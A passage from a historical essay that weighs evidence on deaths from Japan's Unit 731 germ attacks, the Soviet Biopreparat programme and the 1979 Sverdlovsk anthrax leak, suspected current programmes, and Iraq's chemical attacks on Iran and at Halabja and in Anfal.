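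These losses are also the best argument against a very low Chinese toll. The documented deaths in Ningbo, Quzhou and Changde come to fewer than 140, while the attackers lost at least 1,700 men in a single campaign. The soldiers were young and had army doctors, while villagers in the same districts had neither advantage and could not leave when the campaign ended. It would be surprising if the villagers had suffered less, but no reliable count of their losses exists. The Chinese toll for 1942 was therefore likely in the thousands, and Barenblatt's figure of more than 50,000 for Zhejiang cannot be ruled out.

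### Why the attacks failed militarily

Tsuneishi judges even the Ningbo attack, by his account the deadliest of the attacks on cities, a military failure. Heavy bombers had to fly dangerously low over the target, the attack killed about a hundred civilians, and the army gained no ground from it. Plague alarmed people so quickly that officials isolated the district before the disease could spread far, and the Chinese learned from each attack what to look for in the next.

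Ishii had also overestimated how easily he could start an epidemic. In February 1941 he admitted to Kajitsuka Ryuji, the Kwantung Army's chief medical officer, that deliberately spreading disease was "not as easy as some people think, and as I once thought". He said that disease spread easily in nature, but that anyone trying to spread it artificially met many obstacles.

Johnson judges the attacks more successful. The Japanese called the expeditions of 1940 to 1942 successful, Ishii had a film made about the first one, and the attacks started epidemics that lasted about a month. But Ishii had good reason to overstate his success. Kawashima Kiyoshi, a former head of the unit's bacteria production, testified that Ishii returned from Tokyo in June 1941 reporting that the general staff praised the work and wanted it to continue. Ishii's admission to Kajitsuka four months earlier deserves more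 weight because it went against his interests.

The army's later conduct also supports Tsuneishi. The general staff lost confidence in the weapons after the Zhejiang losses. In 1944 the army sent a small team towards the Pacific island of Saipan to use plague fleas against American forces, but the men never returned and the plan failed.

Tsuneishi's verdict does not directly contradict the high estimates of Chinese civilian deaths, because an epidemic can kill villagers for months without helping the army that started it. Tsuneishi gives no estimate of Chinese deaths in 1942, and much of the disagreement is about that year.

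### The estimates in the hundreds of thousands

Harris thought that hundreds of thousands of people died, including tens of thousands in field tests and in epidemics that broke out in Manchuria during and after the war. But he acknowledged that no reliable count exists because so many records were destroyed. The Chinese government's information website gives a figure of more than 300,000 deaths from Japanese biological weapons, without a breakdown by place (Xu, 2025, *Evidence mounts of Japan's wartime atrocities*).

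Barenblatt does break the total down, which makes it possible to see where the deaths are supposed to have occurred.

| Place | Disease | Deaths according to Barenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| Yunnan, 1942 | Cholera | At least 210,000 |
| Shandong, 1943 | Cholera | 200,000 |
| Zhejiang, 1942 | Plague and cholera | More than 50,000 |
| Inner Mongolia | Plague | More than 20,000 |
| Changde | Plague | More than 10,400 |

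The itemised deaths add up to about 490,000, and Barenblatt believes that hundreds of thousands more people died elsewhere. More than four-fifths of the 490,000 died in the two cholera epidemics in Yunnan and Shandong. Whether germ warfare killed tens of thousands of Chinese people or half a million therefore depends largely on whether the Japanese army caused those two epidemics.

Barenblatt writes that Japanese aircraft bombed the city of Baoshan, in Yunnan, in early May 1942 and killed about 10,000 people. By his account, a Japanese team had already contaminated the city's water with cholera, and aircraft dropped more of it the next day on refugees fleeing to the countryside. But cholera also spreads easily on its own in a ruined city full of refugees, so we cannot tell from the epidemic's death toll how many people the attack infected.

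Cholera was present in China before Ishii's unit carried out any attacks. An epidemic reached Manchuria from the south in 1931, and when it returned in 1932, Ishii's researchers collected samples in about 40 cities there. Natural outbreaks like these make it hard to identify the effects of attacks, and plague in Manchuria presents the same problem. Tsuneishi's lecture lists Nong'an, a town near Changchun, among the places that Ishii's men attacked, but it was also one of the two places where Unit 731 went in 1940 to contain an epidemic. The same organisation may have started an outbreak, treated it and studied it, and its records would not necessarily distinguish between these activities.

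Survivor testimony can show that an epidemic occurred but seldom where it began. Barenblatt quotes Zuo Yongquan, who was six in May 1942 and lost his whole family to the cholera or the bombing. His memory is good evidence of a catastrophe in Baoshan, but a child could not have known how the germs reached the water.

The evidence supports only a wide range for the death toll. By the most careful counts, attacks on named towns killed fewer than 140 people. The Zhejiang campaign probably killed thousands of Chinese civilians and may have killed tens of thousands. A total in the hundreds of thousands is possible, but it requires attributing entire wartime epidemics to the Japanese army, which the published evidence does not yet justify.

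### The trial, the immunity deal and the archives

Unit 731 destroyed much of the evidence when Japan surrendered. It demolished its buildings, burned almost all its records and killed the remaining prisoners. Most of the staff escaped to Japan, but Soviet forces captured some.

The Soviet Union tried twelve men at Khabarovsk in December 1949 and sentenced them to between two and 25 years in prison. All had gone home by 1956 except one, who killed himself shortly before his return. Moscow published the trial record in 1950. Readers had some reason to distrust it, because Moscow made false germ-warfare charges soon afterwards, during the Korean War. The testimony also contains mistakes. One defendant, Nishi Toshihide, dated the Ningbo expedition to between May and July 1940, months too early. But Imoto's diary and Kaneko's thesis, which came to light in Japan decades later, confirm the central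 claims about the air attacks.

The United States prosecuted nobody from Unit 731. American investigators began questioning its officers in September 1945, and their first two reports contained nothing about experiments on people. Kitano Masaji, who had commanded the unit for part of the war, later told Tsuneishi that Japan's intelligence chief had instructed him to keep quiet about the experiments. Ishii had staged his own funeral to mislead investigators. Late in 1946 the Soviet Union told the Americans that it intended to prosecute. When the Americans questioned Ishii again, he confirmed the broad outline of the charges.

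The Americans then granted the unit's members immunity in exchange for their research data. They wanted results from human subjects, which their own scientists could not ethically obtain, and they wanted to keep them from the Soviet Union. Harris concluded that the data were of minor significance at best. Johnson argues that the data met American expectations but that the bargain was still unjustified.

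The immunity deal damaged the historical record because no American court tested the evidence or called Chinese witnesses. But the doctors described their victims because they no longer risked prison for it, and without the deal there would have been no report by Hill and Victor and no count of 850.

In December 2025 China's National Archives Administration released copies of Russian files dating from 1939 to 1950, including the interrogations that preceded the Khabarovsk trial. Xu reports that Soviet experts rejected the excuse that the unit was growing bacteria for vaccines, and that Kawashima admitted the experiments were criminal. A Chinese archives official said the files completed a chain of evidence for an organised state crime. The files add detail to the case against the Japanese army and support it, but historians already knew about the three expeditions they describe, which took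 place from 1940 to 1942. Xu's figure of more than 300,000 deaths comes from the government website, not the files. Gong Wenjing, who directs a research centre on Unit 731 in Harbin, says the interrogations contain casualty data, which historians could now compare with the list of 850 specimens.

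## The Soviet Biopreparat programme and the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax leak

The Soviet Union began working on germ weapons in the 1920s and was still doing so when it tried Japanese officers for germ warfare at Khabarovsk in 1949. Its programme became the largest that historians know of and continued for about 17 years after the treaty banning such weapons came into force. In its worst known accident, in 1979, anthrax escaped from an army laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

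### A weapons programme with a civilian cover

The Soviet army ran the early laboratories. After the Second World War it built a complex in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. Ken Alibek, who later helped to run the programme, wrote that the builders worked from documents captured from Japan's Unit 731. In the 1950s the government also began hiding germ-weapon production lines inside new civilian factories, which could switch to military work if war came. The first large factory of this kind was a chemical plant at Berdsk, near Novosibirsk.

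In April 1974 the Soviet government created Biopreparat, an agency that supposedly made medicines and vaccines. Five of its main institutes did military research, including work on making microbes resistant to ordinary drugs. Biopreparat also had three pilot plants and five factories that could serve civilian or military purposes. The United States had given up its own biological weapons programme in 1969, and the Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The convention took effect in 1975. Biopreparat's civilian cover exploited the convention's exception for peaceful work, which no inspectors policed.

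Most estimates of Biopreparat's staff fall between 30,000 and 40,000. Adding the army's laboratories and the work done under other ministries brings the total to about 60,000. These numbers rely heavily on defectors' accounts. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a programme about ten times larger than Western intelligence had suspected. Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director, moved to the United States in 1992 and broadly confirmed this account. Both had been senior enough to know, but defectors have an incentive to make their information seem important. The headcount also reveals little about what the staff did, and many probably did ordinary work, as in Ishii's network.

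Britain and the United States first raised Pasechnik's account with Moscow in private. Their experts toured four sites in January 1991, and in April 1992 President Boris Yeltsin publicly acknowledged that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme.

### Tainted meat

The outbreak in Sverdlovsk began on 4 April 1979. People in the south of the city developed fever, coughs and difficulty breathing, and those who died usually died about three days after their first symptoms. Laboratory tests identified anthrax on 11 April. City officials then sent suspected cases to a single hospital and gave antibiotics to patients' households. Fire brigades washed down buildings and trees, police shot stray dogs, and clinics vaccinated about 80 per cent of the 59,000 adults they considered eligible.

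Officials told the public that meat from sick animals had caused the outbreak. Posters warned people not to eat uninspected meat, and guards at roadblocks burned any meat they found coming from the south. The army took almost no part in the response. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* reports that the army did not even tell local health authorities what had happened, and that they might have saved more people if they had known.

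News of the outbreak reached the West in the autumn of 1979 and appeared in newspapers early in 1980. Soviet medical, veterinary and legal journals gave the same explanation that year, adding that some people had caught skin infections from handling diseased animals. American agencies believed instead that the victims had inhaled spores from the military laboratory. If so, the accident was also evidence of a treaty violation, since the amount of spores might have had no peaceful justification.

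Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, was not convinced by the American case. He was also disputing Washington's accusation that Soviet-backed forces in Southeast Asia were spraying a toxin known as "yellow rain". He and other scientists concluded that the yellow spots were bee droppings. In 1988 two Soviet doctors came to the United States and described 96 cases of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, 79 intestinal and 17 on the skin. All 64 deaths were among the intestinal cases. Meselson and several colleagues thought the account plausible but wanted more evidence.

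The official story weakened once the Soviet press became freer. From 1990 journalists published interviews with Sverdlovsk doctors who doubted it, while officers at the laboratory said they had only been improving a vaccine and knew of no escape. In May 1992 a newspaper quoted President Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, as saying the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause". But the head of Yeltsin's own disarmament committee then expressed doubt that the infection came from the military site.

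### The map and the wind

Meselson's team reached Sverdlovsk in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. Local doctors said that the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, but two pathologists had kept notes and tissue from their 1979 autopsies. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) reported that this material pointed to inhaled spores. That contradicted the Soviet account of intestinal infection, but it did not show where the spores had come from.

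To find the source, the team reconstructed where the victims had been. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin directed interviews with the families of 43 of the dead and with nine survivors or their relatives. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) mapped the probable daytime locations of 66 patients, including survivors, during the first week of April. Fifty-seven were in a strip about four kilometres long, from Compound 19, the army's microbiology site, to the southern edge of the city. Three others worked elsewhere but lived in the strip. Of the remaining six, three had jobs that could have taken them there, such as driving a truck.

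The date of the leak came from five infected men who lived and worked well away from the strip. They were reservists who had attended classes that week at Compound 32, the army base next to Compound 19, and had gone home each evening. The classes began on Monday 2 April, a date one family confirmed from a diary, so the men must have been infected on or after that Monday. The first patient with a known date of onset fell ill on the Wednesday.

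Weather records from the city's airport narrowed this down further. The wind blew along the line of the strip from 4 a.m. until 7 p.m. on 2 April, but fewer than 2 per cent of readings from the rest of the month showed a wind from that direction. Farther out, livestock died of anthrax in six villages on the same line, as far as 50 kilometres from the compound.

The dates of the livestock deaths do not fit the official story, which blamed meat from infected animals. If meat had infected people, the animals should have fallen ill first. The earliest animal deaths with a confirmed diagnosis were on 5 April, a day after the first human case. Some documents mention a sheep slaughtered on 28 March and another that died on 3 April, but the team found no diagnosis for either. In Abramovo, a village that lost seven sheep and a cow, the owners said nobody had caught anthrax. Meat sold around a city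 would also be unlikely to make people ill only in a narrow strip, or to infect ten workers in one building of a ceramics factory.

The head of Yeltsin's committee objected that a leak from Compound 19 should have caused far more cases close to the site than farther away. Meselson and colleagues replied that a cloud widens as it travels, reaching more people even as it thins, so infections fall off slowly with distance. Meselson's team also did not know exactly where people inside the two compounds had been. The objection does not overturn their conclusion, because the evidence from the victims, the animals and the wind all indicates the same place and day.

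In 2016, American researchers published the genome of the bacterium, recovered from two autopsy specimens, according to the trade magazine Infection Control Today. The strain resembled natural ones from Russia, and the researchers found no sign that anyone had engineered it or made it resistant to drugs. This argues against the idea that an engineered strain killed the victims. It does not by itself rule out contaminated meat as the source, since a sheep could have carried a natural strain, so the case for a leak still depends mainly on the map of cases and the wind direction.

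The army has never published an account of what went wrong. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives the usual explanation that someone removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and nobody replaced it before the machines ran again. Alibek, who told this story second-hand, dated it to the last Friday of March, which is probably wrong because the reservists did not arrive until the following Monday. A missing filter is still plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that the anthrax came from Compound 19.

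### Why the death toll varies

The figure of 66 deaths is based on a list of 68 names that officials compiled from KGB records and the Russian government used to compensate families. Meselson and colleagues removed three people whose tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and added one unidentified man from the autopsy notes. They also found 11 survivors, bringing the documented cases to 77.

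Witnesses and the press gave higher figures. *Epidemiological indicators* reports a witness's estimate of about 105 deaths and an article's figure of up to a thousand, and *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* lists "100+". The gap exists because the KGB took or destroyed the hospital records, so there are no official records to check rumours against.

The surviving sources make a thousand deaths very unlikely. The team compared the 68 names with other evidence:

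| Source | Deaths recorded | Also on the list of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Autopsies that found anthrax | 42 | 41 |
| Graves in the anthrax section of the cemetery | 66 | 61, with the other 5 unreadable |
| Hospital lists | 48 | 46 |

If the list had missed most of the dead, the other sources should have turned up many more people who were not on it. These sources are not fully independent, though, since all depend on patients who passed through the city's hospitals and cemetery. The team did not interview anyone in Compound 19, where about 5,000 people lived, and the army could have buried some of its own dead elsewhere. The toll could therefore be somewhat above 66, and 105 cannot be ruled out.

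### Other deaths linked to the Soviet programme

In 1971 smallpox broke out in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea in Soviet Kazakhstan. Ten people caught it and three died, all of them unvaccinated. The first patient was a young scientist on a research ship that had sailed near Vozrozhdeniya Island, where the army tested germ weapons. Soviet doctors thought she had caught it at a port where the ship had stopped. Moscow did not tell the World Health Organization, which was then close to eradicating smallpox. The outbreak became widely known only in 2002, when a Soviet medical report on it reached American researchers. Shortly before that, Pyotr Burgasov, a former deputy health minister, had said that a weapons test on the island caused it. His statement went against the Soviet government's interest, but he had also co-written the 1988 account that blamed tainted meat for the Sverdlovsk deaths.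 A weapons test is a plausible but unproven cause of the Aralsk outbreak.

There are few claims of deliberate Soviet use. Alibek came to believe that Soviet troops had spread tularaemia, a disease of rodents that people can catch, among German soldiers before the battle of Stalingrad. Other researchers found that the disease was already common in the area and that the collapse of farming and sanitation could explain the epidemic. The KGB probably supplied the ricin that killed Georgi Markov in 1978, according to a former KGB general, but Bulgarian agents carried out the murder.

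The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared to make germ weapons on an industrial scale, but it is known to have killed fewer than a hundred people. Almost all were Soviet citizens, and the best-documented deaths were accidental. The true number may be higher. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events* notes that a government breaking the convention must also hide any accidents, and that outsiders usually learn of them only years later. Meselson's team could not get into Sverdlovsk until the Soviet Union collapsed. Still, a large attack on another country would have been much harder to hide than a leak, and no good evidence of one has emerged since the archives partly opened.

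### How many states had programmes, and how often they used them

The Soviet programme was unusually large, but many other governments also had one. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* lists eleven governments, based on two historical reviews.

| State | Offensive biological programme |
|---|---|
| Germany | 1915 to 1918 |
| Soviet Union | 1920 to 1992 |
| France | 1921 to 1926, 1935 to 1940, and 1947 to 1972 |
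| United Kingdom | 1925 to 1957 |
| Canada | 1925 to 1969 |
| Japan | 1931 to 1945 |
| Hungary | 1938 to 1944 |
| United States | 1942 to 1969 |
| Poland | 1945 to about 1960 |
| Iraq | 1974 to 1990 |
| South Africa | 1981 to 1994 |

The list is probably too short, because it omits China and North Korea. The US government believes that China had a programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s and that North Korea has had the capability since the 1960s.

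The same study counts 18 uses or possible uses of biological weapons by states between 1915 and 2000. The programmes in the table ran for about 280 years in total, so there was roughly one use or possible use for every 15 years that a state had a programme. Iraq filled weapons with biological agents before the 1991 Gulf War but did not fire them.

Dividing the 18 cases by 85 years gives about a 20 per cent chance of biological warfare in any year. The study halves this to 10 per cent because many of the cases happened during wars between great powers, which are rare. Even that may be too high today, because most of the 18 cases happened before the 1972 convention and the states responsible no longer have programmes.

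The study's estimate of how many people such attacks kill is weaker. It mixes deaths, casualties and cases of disease. Its upper range includes an estimated 30,000 deaths from one Japanese attack in China, and figures for that campaign are very uncertain. Its lowest figure, 66 deaths, appears to be the toll of the Sverdlovsk leak, which was not an attack.

The phrase "possible uses" also covers some doubtful cases, including the disputed anthrax epidemic in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, in the late 1970s, during the white-minority government's war against insurgents. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events* records it as intentional, with thousands infected and at least 82 dead. *The Rhodesian Anthrax Epidemic*, a 2025 paper, sets out the case for a natural outbreak. About 95 per cent of the patients whom doctors saw had simple skin infections, most recovered with penicillin, and many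 people had eaten infected meat. A far larger share of the Sverdlovsk victims had the disease in their lungs, which makes an airborne release in Rhodesia unlikely. The comparison is less useful against the charge that government forces infected cattle, because people who handled the carcasses would have caught the skin form either way. Those who suspect an attack also note that no neighbouring country reported a similar epidemic.

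### Suspected programmes today

The US State Department (2025) accuses two governments of having current offensive biological programmes and makes weaker charges against two more. Its compliance report was published in April and covers 2024.

| Country | American assessment |
|---|---|
| Russia | Maintains an offensive programme inherited from the Soviet Union |
| North Korea | Has a dedicated national offensive programme |
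| Iran | Has not given up its intention to research agents and toxins for offensive purposes |
| China | Has done toxin research of possible military use, and may not have eliminated its old programme |

The department argues that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it. It points to costly renovations at a defence ministry institute in Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, that once worked on turning viruses into weapons. Russia states in its yearly declarations under the convention that it has "nothing new to declare", and Russian law makes it a crime to disclose information about the old programme. North Korea has not filed a declaration since 1990. The department says China could probably use public AI tools to advance work relevant to biological weapons.

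The public version of these conclusions gives little of the intelligence behind them. Renovating a laboratory is consistent with defensive research. Secrecy is stronger evidence in Russia's case than it would be elsewhere, because Moscow lied about Sverdlovsk for over a decade. Earlier American accusations were right about Sverdlovsk and apparently wrong about yellow rain. In June 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published allegations by Tulsi Gabbard about laboratories in Ukraine, which Ukraine denied. Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter, noted that the allegations echoed the Kremlin's own claims and that two of the slides came from a Russian disinformation briefing.

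Telling an accident from something worse is still difficult. *Dozens quarantined in Siberia after plague institute lab worker dies* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that a worker at a plague research institute in the Irkutsk region died in undisclosed circumstances in October 2026, and that the authorities quarantined dozens of people. Russia told the World Health Organization that there were no plague cases in the city, according to *What do we know about death of anti-plague researcher in Siberia* (The Irish Times, 2026). Plague occurs naturally in Siberian wildlife, so an institute there has good reason to study it, and there is no public evidence of a link to weapons.

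In a 2025 article summarised by the Center for Global Security Research (2026), Glenn Cross and Seth Carus call fears of a new biological arms race overstated and describe the threat as a few "persistent problem actors". They argue that few other states are likely to start programmes soon, because governments have struggled to find a military use for biological weapons and association with them is politically damaging. Ishii's failures in China support the first reason. The Soviet Union fits their argument less well, because its leaders kept expanding the programme for decades without having shown that the weapons would work in a war, and Biopreparat's secrecy protected them from most of the political damage.

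## Iraq's chemical attacks and its unused biological weapons

Iraq prepared both chemical and biological weapons under Saddam Hussein, its president from 1979 to 2003. Its forces used chemical weapons against Iran and against Iraq's own Kurds during the Iran-Iraq War of 1980 to 1988, killing roughly 8,000 to 35,000 people, depending on the estimate. They never used the biological weapons they had loaded into bombs and missiles before the 1991 Gulf War.

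### A programme built with foreign supplies

The Iraqi army opened a small chemical weapons laboratory near Baghdad in 1971. The United Nations' *Overview of the chemical weapon programme of Iraq* (2006), which draws on the work of UN weapons inspectors, finds no clear evidence of what Iraq intended at that stage. An institute under the security services took over the work in 1974 and started building factories the next year, but the institute closed in 1978 and construction stopped.

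Iraq revived the project because of its war with Iran, which it invaded in September 1980 and failed to defeat quickly. By 1981 Iraq faced defeat by a country with far more soldiers, and the government began making chemical weapons on a large scale. By the end of 1984 it had produced hundreds of tons of agent and given the army several thousand filled munitions.

In the early 1980s Iraq could make neither the equipment nor the main ingredients for chemical weapons, so it bought them abroad through an agency that claimed to produce pesticides. The cover was convincing because Iraqi farmers did need pesticides. According to the Wilson Center's *We attacked them with chemical weapons and they attacked us*, a study of captured Iraqi records, Iraq built its programme through purchases on the open market between 1980 and 1984. The United States then condemned Iraq's use of gas and tightened its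 controls on chemical exports.

Other suppliers withdrew, but the Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat kept selling. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010), which summarises the Dutch judgments against him, he delivered more than 1,100 tons of an ingredient of mustard gas in 20 shipments between 1985 and early 1988. Dutch appeal judges found that Iraq depended entirely on these deliveries for that ingredient from 1985 and that he acted only for profit. Private traders therefore made much of the campaign possible, though the Iraqi government decided to gas people.

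Iraq declared that it had made about 3,850 tons of chemical agent by 1991 and had used more than 101,000 chemical munitions in combat. Inspectors could not fully check either number, because Iraq said it had destroyed the records and its army had already used most of the weapons.

### From emergency defence to planned offensives

Iraq first used gas on a large scale around the end of 1983, mainly to stop Iranian attacks. In March 1984 its forces began using tabun, a nerve agent German chemists discovered in the 1930s. Honeyman and colleagues describe this war as the first verified use of nerve agents in battle. The early attacks often went wrong. Wind carried gas back over Iraqi positions, munitions leaked, and crews had accidents while loading bombs onto aircraft. In June 1985 the army gassed one of its own regiments in a drill meant to reduce soldiers' fear of the weapons.

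Iraq also planned to use gas to break Iranian defences before an assault, but putting this into practice took years. Zanders, in The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War*, dates Iraq's first successful use of gas in offensive operations to early 1988. By then, infantry in protective suits routinely advanced on Iranian positions straight after a chemical bombardment. That April, Iraqi forces used gas when they recaptured the Fao peninsula, which Iran had held since 1986.

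Ordinary combat units fired the weapons under special directives. Iraq probably issued these in Saddam's name, according to the United Nations overview. Iraq told the inspectors that gas had significantly affected the outcome of the war. The Iraq Survey Group, which investigated Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, judged that Saddam believed gas had halted Iranian ground offensives. Both views come from the side that ordered the attacks, and gas was not the only pressure on Iran. In early 1988 Iraq also fired as many as 182 missiles in 52 days, many of them at Tehran.

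Iran probably used chemical weapons too, on a much smaller scale. Iraqi intelligence recorded eight Iranian attacks with mustard gas or other toxic agents between April 1987 and May 1988, and several with tear gas. Zanders is sceptical, arguing that a few munitions do not amount to a capacity for chemical warfare. The analyst Michael Eisenstadt gives the records more weight because Iraqi officials wrote them in secret for their own forces. Even if all eight attacks happened, Iraq caused almost all of the harm. The Wilson Center article concludes that Iraq's own gas probably hurt many more Iraqi soldiers than Iran's did.

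### How many Iranians died

The lowest estimate of Iranian deaths from chemical weapons is about 5,000. In 1989 an Iranian doctor, A. Foroutan, estimated that cyanide had killed about 500 Iranians, which according to The Trench was about a tenth of the total. The highest estimate considered here is 30,000, from Honeyman and colleagues, who do not say how many of the dead were soldiers or when they died.

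The estimates may differ partly because a doctor writing in 1989 could not count people who died of lung disease or cancer in the 1990s. If the 30,000 includes such deaths, both estimates could be right, but five people would have died later for every one who died during the war. Honeyman and colleagues list long-term injuries separately, which suggests they mean that the attacks themselves killed 30,000 people.

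The estimate of 30,000 Iranian deaths is hard to believe when compared with the First World War. Armies in that war used about 124,000 tons of gas and killed at most 90,000 soldiers with it. Iraq made only about a thirtieth as much, so if it killed 30,000 Iranians, each ton killed more than ten times as many people as in the earlier war. Some increase is likely, because nerve agents are deadlier than chlorine or mustard gas, but even 5,000 deaths would make Iraqi gas almost twice as deadly per ton. Deaths during the war were probably much closer to 5,000 than to 30,000.

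The figure of 5,000 may still be too low. The title of Foroutan's paper refers to five years of attacks, so the paper may not cover the whole war. Doctors could also easily miss soldiers who died at the front before reaching a hospital, and a count based on military patients would leave out civilians in western Iran. The Dutch appeal judges found that the attacks killed at least thousands of civilians, but their figure combines Iranians with Iraqi Kurds.

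As with the First World War figures, writers can mistake casualties for deaths. After Iraq gassed the Iraqi Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988, Iran reported 12,500 casualties, including more than 5,500 deaths.

### The attack on Halabja

Halabja, a few miles from the Iranian border, normally had about 40,000 residents, but villagers displaced by the war had raised its population to 60,000 or more. Human Rights Watch's *First Anfal* reconstructs the attack from interviews with survivors and captured Iraqi documents. In March 1988 the Iraqi army was besieging the headquarters of the Patriotic Union of Kurdistan (PUK), a Kurdish insurgent group. The PUK and Iranian troops moved on Halabja to draw some of the besiegers away, and by the night of 15 March Iranian soldiers were parading through the town.

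Iraqi aircraft and artillery attacked the next morning with conventional weapons, and most families took shelter. At about three in the afternoon, people in the shelters noticed a smell that many compared to apples or perfume. The gas fell mainly on the north of the town, away from the military bases. When people came out, they found bodies in doorways and cars. Thousands fled towards Iran through freezing rain, and many children died on the way. Iranian helicopters collected survivors the following afternoon.

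The firmest figure for the dead is 3,200, the number of names the Kurdish researcher Shorsh Resool compiled from interviews with survivors. It is a minimum, because some families may have left nobody to report them and many people in town were newcomers. Iranian soldiers buried about 3,000 victims in mass graves, other bodies still lay in the streets four months later, and some of the injured died in Iran.

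| Source | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|
| Resool's list of names | 3,200 | Not counted |
| Kurdistan Regional Government, the authority in Iraq's Kurdish region | 3,200 to 5,000 | 7,000 to 10,000 |
| Honeyman and colleagues | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Iranian government, 1988 | More than 5,500 | About 7,000 |
| Press and advocacy estimates | 4,000 to 7,000 | Not given |

The usual estimate of 5,000 is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it with names. Estimates of 7,000 would be correct only if Resool missed more than half of the dead.

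### The claim that Iran was to blame

A week after the attack on Halabja, the US State Department said that Iraq appeared to have used chemical weapons there but that Iran might have fired chemical shells as well. In a report the same day, American military intelligence attributed most of the casualties to a cyanide compound that it said Iraq had never used. In later versions of this account, Iranian troops had killed most of the victims with cyanide after mistaking them for Iraqi soldiers. The United States favoured Iraq in the war, and Zanders suspects that some of the intelligence came from Iraq.

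The theory had some medical support. The medical charity Médecins sans Frontières visited in late March and concluded that cyanide had very probably been used alongside mustard gas. But a heavy dose of nerve agent can produce signs similar to those of cyanide poisoning, and tabun can release cyanide when it burns or breaks down. Six samples from a second mission in April contained no cyanide, though the delay may explain that. Three of them showed signs of a nerve agent.

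Other evidence points more directly to Iraq. Witnesses saw Iraqi markings on the low-flying aircraft. On 11 April 1988 an Iraqi military intelligence office sent a telex about a video of "the Iraqi chemical attack on Halabja". Iraqi officials publicly blamed Iran, but the captured Iraqi records, which describe Iran's use of gas elsewhere, contain no such claim. The closest Iranian attack in those records came two weeks after Halabja, when Iranian troops fired 20 mustard shells at an Iraqi division. Iran also lacked the stocks, training and delivery systems to kill thousands of people with cyanide in the open.

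### The Anfal campaign

Anfal was the Iraqi government's campaign against the rural Kurds, which the army carried out in eight stages between February and September 1988. Human Rights Watch's *Genocide in Iraq* (1993) estimates that the government killed at least 50,000 Kurds and possibly 100,000. Halabja was not formally part of the campaign because it was a town, so its survivors were not sent to the camps the army had set up for the families of insurgents.

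Troops used gas in every stage of Anfal, but most victims died in other ways, many of them by firing squad. The German broadcaster DW reports that chemical weapons killed some 182,000 Kurds in the campaign. That number exceeds Human Rights Watch's highest estimate for all killings in Anfal, so it is not a reliable count of chemical deaths.

No reliable total exists for the gas deaths outside Halabja. Human Rights Watch documented chemical attacks on at least 60 villages in 1987 and 1988 and thinks the true number may be considerably higher. The individual attacks it describes caused far fewer casualties than the one on Halabja. At Haladin in June 1987, one shell killed a man and six members of his family. At Shanakhseh, where PUK fighters and fleeing families had gathered in March 1988, a local commander thought gas had killed as many as 28 people and injured about 300. If these cases are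 typical, gas killed hundreds of people in the villages, perhaps a few thousand.

Its effect on morale was much greater than one would expect from these numbers. The PUK's headquarters fell within three days of Halabja, and the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, writes that the Kurdish insurgency collapsed overnight. But the government already had overwhelming force. According to Human Rights Watch, it sent up to 200,000 troops, including a chemical weapons battalion, into the last stage of Anfal, against insurgents its own intelligence estimated at no more than 2,600.

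### The court judgments

An Iraqi tribunal charged Saddam Hussein over the Halabja attack, but Iraq hanged him for another crime in December 2006, before he could stand trial for Halabja. The tribunal convicted his cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid over Halabja. Al-Majid, whom Kurds called "Chemical Ali", had run the ruling party's organisation in northern Iraq. Iraq hanged al-Majid in January 2010.

Dutch courts issued the fullest judgments on Iraq's suppliers. In December 2005 a court in The Hague sentenced van Anraat to 15 years in prison for complicity in war crimes. It acquitted him of complicity in genocide because the prosecution had not proved that he had genocidal intent. But the judges found that Iraq had meant to destroy the Kurdish population, and JURIST's *Dutch court rules Kurd gassing genocide, convicts businessman of war crimes complicity* (2005) reported that no court had previously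 called these killings genocide.

The appeal court confirmed the acquittal in 2007 but raised the sentence to 17 years. *Genocide v. war crimes in the Van Anraat appeal* reports that the appeal court's reasoning on genocide differed significantly from the trial court's. Opinio Juris' *Dutch Court Concludes Anfal Campaign Wasn't Genocide* (2007) read the judgment as rejecting the genocide finding altogether. The Dutch case is therefore weak support for treating the genocide question as legally settled, but its findings on the attacks and van Anraat's part in them are much firmer. In 2009 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the conviction but cut the sentence by six months because the case had taken so long (International Crimes Database, *Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat v. The Netherlands*).

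### Survivors' illnesses

Honeyman and colleagues list scarred lungs, cancers and reproductive problems among survivors of the Iran–Iraq war. A 2009 US government editorial published by VOA reports more colon cancer, miscarriages and infertility at Halabja. Poverty and years of war may account for some of this illness.

The same caution applies to mental illness. The clinical psychologist Ibrahim Mohammed examined 500 survivors and found that about four in five met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder, according to DW. These survivors had also lost relatives, lived as refugees and returned to a town that the army had demolished.

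People injured at Halabja are still dying of their wounds, but these deaths change the town's toll only slightly. Yarahmad, reporting from Halabja, quotes the head of a survivors' society as saying that 89 people had died of their wounds since 2003 and that more than 400 still needed treatment. The count leaves out the first 15 years, when more of the badly injured probably died, but it gives little support to the five-to-one ratio of later to immediate deaths that the two Iranian estimates would require. The ratio may be different for Iran, because many of its victims were soldiers who survived mustard gas.

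### The biological weapons

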